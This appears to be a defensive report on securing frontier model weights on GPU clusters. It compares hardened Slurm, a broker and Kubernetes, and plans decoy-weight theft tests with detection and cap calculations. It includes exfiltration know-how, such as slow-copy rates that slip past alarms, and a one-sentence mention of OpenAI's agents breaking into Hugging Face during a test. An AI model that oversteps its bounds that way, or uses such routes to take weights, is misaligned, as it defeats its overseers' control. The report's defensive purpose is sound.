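Kubernetes can take a lot of work to run on a supercomputer, as Isambard-AI shows. Its nodes communicate over Slingshot, a fast network that, like InfiniBand, lets data bypass the Linux kernel. Kubernetes' ordinary network policies apply only to traffic that passes through the kernel, so Watson and colleagues had to add isolation at a lower level.

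Slingshot can give each job a network number, and its switches deliver a packet only to a receiver with the same number. On a Slurm cluster, a plugin can set this up. For Kubernetes, Watson and colleagues installed modified versions of the network driver and two libraries, which tie the number to a container in a way the program inside can't change. In a test they describe as preliminary, a third container tried to listen in on traffic between two others, using identifiers that belonged to one of them, and failed.

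The effect on speed was modest. A small message took about 3.11 microseconds to travel between Kubernetes containers, compared with 2.22 between programs started through Slurm. Nearly all of the extra 0.89 microseconds came from Kubernetes itself, not from the added isolation. Large transfers still reached the network's maximum of 200 gigabits per second. Training jobs mostly move large blocks of data, so they should lose little speed, though the team didn't test a full-size training run.

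The security result was less satisfactory. Jobs that used the fast network had to run in a namespace that gave them extensive privileges on the node. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a broad attack surface and undermines the isolation they wanted. Their setup also depends on a device manager that its makers wrote for agricultural sensors and probably no longer maintain. A developer that copied this setup could get a weaker boundary around its training jobs than it would expect from the list of Kubernetes features.

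### Starting and placing thousands of processes

A large training job can't begin until all its processes are running. Kubernetes was developed mainly for web services, where each copy of a program can start as soon as there is room for it. A training job that started this way might hold 900 nodes idle while it waited for the last 100. Add-ons such as Kueue and Volcano solve this by reserving all the nodes together, but Watson and colleagues find that tools like Volcano are often less mature than Slurm, which has been developed over decades.

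Starting so many containers also takes time. At Meta, the median job takes 150 seconds to obtain and set up its containers, and Choudhury and colleagues report that the largest language model jobs can take ten minutes or longer. If the example cluster restarted its run ten times a day and each start took ten minutes, it would lose 100 minutes, or 7 per cent of the day. Slurm jobs also take time to start, and Choudhury and colleagues don't compare the two.

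Some of that time may be recoverable. Lockwood points out that when a node fails under Slurm, the whole training job usually crashes. On Kubernetes, the Ray framework can start a replacement process on a spare node and leave the rest of the job in place. ZenML's *Scaling AI Training and Inference Infrastructure with GKE Dynamic Slicing on TPUs* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that Anthropic and Google cut the time to prepare groups of Google's AI chips from 10–30 minutes to under a minute.

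Cluster size is no longer a strong argument against Kubernetes. Google's service supports clusters of 65,000 nodes, and its engineers have run one with 130,000 as an experiment (Massri and Różacki, 2025, *How Google Does It*). But AWS had to redesign the database at the centre of Kubernetes to reach 100,000 nodes, so a developer with its own hardware can't assume the standard version will reach that size, though it should handle 1,000 nodes comfortably.

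The scheduler also has to place related processes close together. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta divides a job that runs on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Processes that share the work on a single layer exchange data so often that Meta keeps them in one zone of the network. Successive groups of layers can be in different zones, and only the parts of the job that train on different data communicate between buildings. Meta had to adapt MAST to its network layout (@Scale, *Scheduler and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency*, 2024). A developer that left Slurm would have to do similar work on its new scheduler.

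In Meta's arrangement, the model's parameters travel between the buildings along with the gradients, so a low outbound limit around each building would make such a run impossible. The limit would have to go around all the buildings together, and the developer would have to protect the cables between them. The example cluster could avoid this by fitting in one building. With eight GPUs per node, it would have 8,000 GPUs, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 in one building.

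### Moving people and checkpoints

Researchers who know Slurm have to replace years of job scripts and habits. On Kubernetes, they have to package their code in container images and describe each job in a structured file. Those who debug runs by logging in to compute nodes could no longer do so, at least on the nodes that can read the weights. If the developer permanently exempted these researchers, it could go through an expensive migration and still face the original risk to the weights.

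Most Google teams already used the same code repository, review process and build system, so Binary Authorization didn't change their daily work much. Google recruited volunteers in several product groups first and made the check compulsory later. A research team whose members keep code in personal directories would have to adopt shared repositories and reviews before any scheduler could enforce them.

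The developer also has to decide when to start blocking jobs. Google Cloud says Google first ran its policies in a mode that only reported violations. This avoided disruption, but the operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now typically start with enforcement. For a training cluster, the developer could use the reporting mode while researchers test small models, then enforce the policies before loading any protected weights.

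A supercomputing centre doesn't have to convert every machine at once. Watson and colleagues reserved some of Isambard-AI's nodes in Slurm and installed Kubernetes on them, while Slurm kept running the rest. They regard Kubernetes as an addition to Slurm and expect Slurm to keep scheduling the largest jobs. Anthropic's use of EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, shows that a frontier developer can make the opposite choice. But Anthropic has help from Amazon's engineers, and a public supercomputing centre has to serve many more kinds of user.

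Running both systems side by side is risky if both can read the checkpoints, because a thief would use Slurm to avoid the checks on Kubernetes. The safest time to switch is between two training runs. The developer can then create the new model's checkpoints in storage that only the Kubernetes cluster can reach, and delete or lock away the old ones before letting researchers back onto the Slurm nodes.

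## Choosing a design and testing it with decoy weights

The example developer can choose from four designs. It can keep standard Slurm. It can harden Slurm with user separation, stronger logins, divided administrator powers and a separate training cluster. It can put a broker in front of the hardened cluster, so that researchers can propose runs but can't read the weights. Or it can replace Slurm with a system such as Kubernetes and build equivalent controls there.

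The table assumes that the developer sets up each design carefully. The last two designs include a hardware cap on all data leaving the cluster.

| Requirement | Standard Slurm | Hardened Slurm | Hardened Slurm with a broker | Replacement with equivalent controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy limit | Fails: any project member can copy a checkpoint | Fails: members can still read the files | Mostly met: members can't read the files, but approved code can | Mostly met: only a service account reads the files, but its code could leak them |
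| 2. Approved code | Fails: users run any program they like | Fails: nobody checks members' programs | Met: nodes get decryption keys only for signed code | Met: policies check the program, its command and its settings |
| 3. Second approver | Fails: one person can act alone | Partly met: the rule covers administrators but not members' jobs | Met: a colleague approves every run | Met: an approval service covers every run |
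| 4. Node containment | Fails: every node has the shared key | Fails within each cluster: its nodes still share a key | Partly met: a forged identity works but can't decrypt the weights | Mostly met: nodes have separate credentials, but root can use those of the job on its node |
| 5. Outbound limit | Fails: login nodes have no cap | Fails: members can send files from a login node | Met: hardware caps every route out | Met: the same hardware caps every route out |
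| 6. Independent log | Partly met: job records omit file reads | Mostly met: another team keeps the logs, but root can falsify a node's reports | Mostly met: the key service adds its own records, but root can falsify a node's reports | Mostly met: the control plane records each request, but root can falsify a node's reports |

Hardening Slurm helps mainly against outsiders and administrators. A developer that worries about its own researchers needs one of the last two designs, which differ mainly in node containment. Both rely on people to review the code that reads the weights. A developer that already runs Slurm can therefore get most of the protection from a broker, without asking its researchers to learn a new system.

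Kubernetes has more of the necessary parts ready-made, though the developer would also have to guard against container escapes. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) notes that AI data centres have no established security standards of their own, so a developer can't buy a certified design.

Costs are hard to compare. OpenAI reports that its stronger controls caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure, and the cost of building a broker or migrating a frontier cluster isn't public. Staff time is easier to estimate. Keeping two code reviewers available around the clock takes 42 eight-hour shifts a week, which nine people could cover by working up to five shifts each. They could do other work between reviews.

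### A small team aiming at SL2

Suppose 15 people train a 40-billion-parameter model on 20 nodes. They want to stop opportunistic outsiders, and SL2 doesn't cover insiders.

The team should first move every copy of the weights off laptops and personal directories into one restricted place, and require hardware keys to reach it. RAND calls this centralisation a prerequisite for many other controls. The team also has to install updates on production systems within 21 days and keep a qualified person, who can work for an outside company, on call at all times. An accredited outside firm must test the system before the team considers it secure.

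Hardened Slurm is enough for this team, which can copy Lincoln Laboratory's ordinary Linux and Slurm settings and doesn't need the modified kernel. RAND advises organisations near this level to use existing security products, because home-made ones are more likely to introduce new weaknesses than to fix old ones. A home-made broker would carry the same risk.

Any of the 15 people could still take the model. At the illustrative risk of 0.5 per cent per person per year, the chance of at least one theft or lost account is about 7 per cent a year. Sending the 80 GB of weights at 1 gigabit per second would take less than 11 minutes. The team can reasonably accept this risk if a leak would mostly hurt the company itself, but SL2 is the wrong target if the model could help someone cause serious harm.

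At this level, security alone wouldn't justify a migration. Migrating would make sense if the team already served its model on Kubernetes and didn't want to maintain two systems, or if its next model needed SL3 and the team would otherwise have to build a broker.

### A frontier developer on a leased cluster

If the example developer leases its 1,000 nodes from a cloud company that also runs the Slurm controller, the cloud company's administrators can submit jobs as any member of the project group. A developer that wants to reach SL3 can't use this arrangement, because RAND's measures for that level don't allow any outside service to have access to the weights. The measures also forbid keeping weights on machines shared with other organisations, and require any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer.

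The developer should therefore change the lease first, because a broker would protect very little if another company could edit the scripts that run as root on every node. The developer needs sole use of the nodes and storage, and its own staff should run the controller and build the system image. If the cloud company's staff need access for repairs, someone at the developer should approve each visit.

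The lease should also cover firmware. Guo and Tomlinson explain that someone renting a whole physical server may be able to tamper with the software that starts it. The tampering can survive a new operating system and even a new disk, so a previous customer could have left it behind. The cloud company should reinstall and verify the firmware before handing over each node, and state who can use the small controllers used to manage the hardware remotely.

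The next step is the outbound cap, which works with any scheduler and limits every account at once. The broker takes longer to build. Until it's ready, the developer can remove people who never use the checkpoints from the project group, but it shouldn't claim SL3 while the remaining members can still open the files.

Some of the cost is predictable. RAND expects a company at SL3 to have a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of its staff, whichever is larger, so a company with 1,000 employees would need a team of 50. Large customers negotiate leases privately, and the price of the lease terms isn't public.

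Migration would be justified if the cloud company refused to hand over the Slurm controller but agreed to rent bare machines. The developer would then have to build its own control plane anyway, and could choose one without a key shared by every node. Moving to the same company's managed Kubernetes service wouldn't solve the problem, because the company's staff would still run the control plane.

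### A developer preparing for SL4 or SL5

A developer aiming for higher security should start with the building and the hardware. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet its SL4 storage requirements, which include at least a separate room for the developer's machines. It generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next, but advises organisations in a hurry to begin the slowest measures early.

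No scheduler setting can make up for an unsuitable building. Under SL5 as Thiergart and colleagues describe it, equipment that can reach the protected network would sit in windowless, radio-shielded rooms without wireless devices. People would enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and two people with the highest level of vetting would have to be present at all times. RAND's 2026 design for highly secure inference centres also assumes a purpose-built facility, with links that physically allow data to travel in only one direction.

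Meanwhile, the developer can use a broker on Slurm to learn how its researchers cope with approvals and limited output. It should also start talking to chip manufacturers about the security features it will need.

Migration would be justified here if it reduced the software near the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want weight enclaves to contain only necessary software. An enclave that runs one training job for months hardly needs a queue, priorities or accounts for dozens of users, so a small program that starts approved jobs might be enough. Slurm or Kubernetes could continue to schedule experiments outside the enclave. Moving from Slurm to a full Kubernetes installation could give reviewers more code to check.

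Published figures don't show what such a site would cost. For SL4, RAND expects a security team of about 100 people, including at least ten with practical experience of state-level attackers.

### Preparing the decoy

A developer can test its design by asking people to try to steal a worthless checkpoint. On the example cluster, the decoy should be the full 14 TB, including 2 TB of weights, with the same file format, permissions and storage as a real one.

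Random numbers work well as decoy weights because they reveal nothing the real model has learned. They also barely compress without losing precision, so the testers face the same transfer problem as a real thief. RAND notes that the structure of the weights might reveal the model's architecture, so the developer should change the layer sizes while keeping the total size the same.

The testers send whatever they take to a developer-owned server outside the cluster, and that server counts the bytes it receives. The test should happen before any protected weights reach the cluster, since some testers will have root access. If the developer repeats the test during a run, the repeat should use separate nodes and keys that can't reach the real checkpoints.

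A large training job should load and save the decoy during the test. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review of existing standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, cautions that ordinary monitoring may not be feasible at the data rates of AI systems. An alarm that works on a quiet cluster might miss a 2 TB copy while 1,000 nodes are loading 14 TB.

The developer can also leave a second decoy in place permanently. RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights, called a honeypot, on a poorly protected server that no employee has permission to use, with an alert if anyone opens the copy. Many of RAND's experts consider honeypots ineffective. A stranger exploring the cluster might open the fake copy, but a project member already knows where the real checkpoints are and has no reason to touch it. A honeypot is a cheap extra alarm and shouldn't count as one of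 SL3's independent security layers.

### Running the test

For SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding, employee credentials, and the system's design and code. The team can also request any further access it needs to test other parts of the system. This access is reasonable because a real insider could have spent years learning how the cluster works. For SL4, the team also needs experience with foreign intelligence services.

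The testers receive one kind of access at a time so the developer can tell which control failed. The last column gives the expected result for a cluster with a broker.

| Access | What the testers try | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's account | Open the decoy, copy it through Slurm, and propose a run that hides weights in its measurements | The files stay closed, and the reviewer or output gate stops the leak |
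| Root on one training node | Read the node's memory, impersonate other users, and request other nodes' decryption keys | The testers get no other node's key, and the cap limits what they can send out |
| An administrator's account | Start a job under the machine identity, edit root's scripts, raise the outbound cap, and switch off logging | Each change needs a second person, and no cluster account can alter the cap |

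For each attempt, the developer records:

- **Bytes removed.** The receiving server counts these, since an attacker with root could falsify the cluster's own figures.
- **Time to detection.** This runs from the first byte that leaves the cluster to the first alert that reaches a person. The developer should separately record when the transfer stops.
- **Second approval.** The record states whether the system demanded another person's consent, and whether the testers found a way around it.

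The staff who respond to alarms shouldn't know the date of the test. Two senior people should know the timetable, so that they can distinguish the test from a real theft.

The testers should try a slow copy as well as a fast one. At 1 megabit per second, they could copy out about 76 GB in a week without causing a noticeable jump in traffic. RAND's SL3 monitoring covers both unusually long connections and sudden increases in volume, and the slow copy tests whether the monitoring catches long connections.

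The developer then has to test the layers separately. To test the outbound cap, for example, it can give the testers a signed program that deliberately leaks the decoy. If the program gets the decoy out, the cap has failed, even though reviewers would probably have rejected the program.

Smaller tests can continue between the full ones. For SL4, RAND recommends installing a program that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside server from inside the protected area. Human testers should also start from the machine that holds the weights and search for unexpected ways out. OpenAI is investing in having its own models continuously test its boundaries with simulated attacks. These models need firm boundaries too, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an earlier test.

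### An alarm after 30 minutes

Suppose the developer tests hardened Slurm before installing a cap. A tester with a researcher's account opens the decoy and sends it out at 1 gigabit per second (0.125 GB per second). An alarm reaches the security staff after 30 minutes (1,800 seconds). By then, 0.125 × 1,800 = 225 GB has left the cluster, about 11 per cent of the 2 TB of weights.

This result is a failure, even though the catch may look early. If the tester had first compressed the weights to four bits each, 225 GB would be 45 per cent of the model. The 225 GB is also more than the 200 GB effective size that follows from RAND's advice.

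The alarm also doesn't stop the transfer. If the staff took another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, as OpenAI's procedure allows, the loss would reach 450 GB, or 90 per cent of a four-bit copy.

The developer can use the test to set its cap. Suppose it will accept losing at most 20 GB, a tenth of the effective size, and needs an hour to stop a transfer. The cap must be at most 20 GB per hour, or about 44 megabits per second. If the developer wants to keep the connection at 1 gigabit per second, it has to stop the transfer within 160 seconds, which probably requires an automatic cut-off. Limiting the loss from a slow theft that nobody notices for weeks would require a much lower cap.

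### When to hold back a run

A developer aiming at SL3 or above should not load the real weights if the test produces any of these results:

- A researcher's account can open the decoy.
- More data leaves than the limit the developer set before the test.
- The staff learn of a copy only when the testers tell them.
- One administrator can start a job under the machine identity or change root's scripts without a second person.
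- Root on one node gives the testers another node's decryption key.
- The logs don't account for all the bytes that reached the outside server.

The small team at SL2 has to use a different test, because its researchers are supposed to have access. The team should delay its run if someone with a stolen password but no hardware key can log in, or if an account outside the project group can open the decoy.

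The developer should write these conditions down before the test, when nobody yet knows what they will cost. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. The same pressure applies to delaying a run. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, leaving 8,000 GPUs idle costs about $384,000 a day. RAND's SL4 measures give the security team the power to refuse compromises with managers and researchers. Without that power, the team may have to accept a failed test as a problem to fix later.

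Some work can continue while engineers fix the faults. While its largest run was on hold in August 2026, OpenAI did smaller runs and moved safety and alignment work to its new environments first. The example developer could likewise keep testing small models on its general cluster. After each repair, the testers should repeat the attempt that failed.

### What a passed test cannot prove

A passed test is evidence only about attacks like those the testers tried, and ten attempts are too few to show that the failure rate is low even for those. A system that fails to stop 26 per cent of attempts would still stop ten out of ten independent attempts in about one test in 20, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. To rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would need to stop 59 attempts without a failure.

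Real attackers may have better tools than the testers. RAND expects the states that SL4 and SL5 defend against to know of many unreported software flaws. The decoy test also doesn't show whether a guard would accept a bribe or whether two colleagues would agree to steal the weights together. Physical security needs its own test, and no exercise can reliably predict whether employees will stay loyal.

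Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, are also worth stealing, and RAND has since extended its framework to cover them. They are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. With a cap of 44 megabits per second, stealing the 2 TB of weights would take more than four days, but stealing a 5 MB archive of training code would take about a second.
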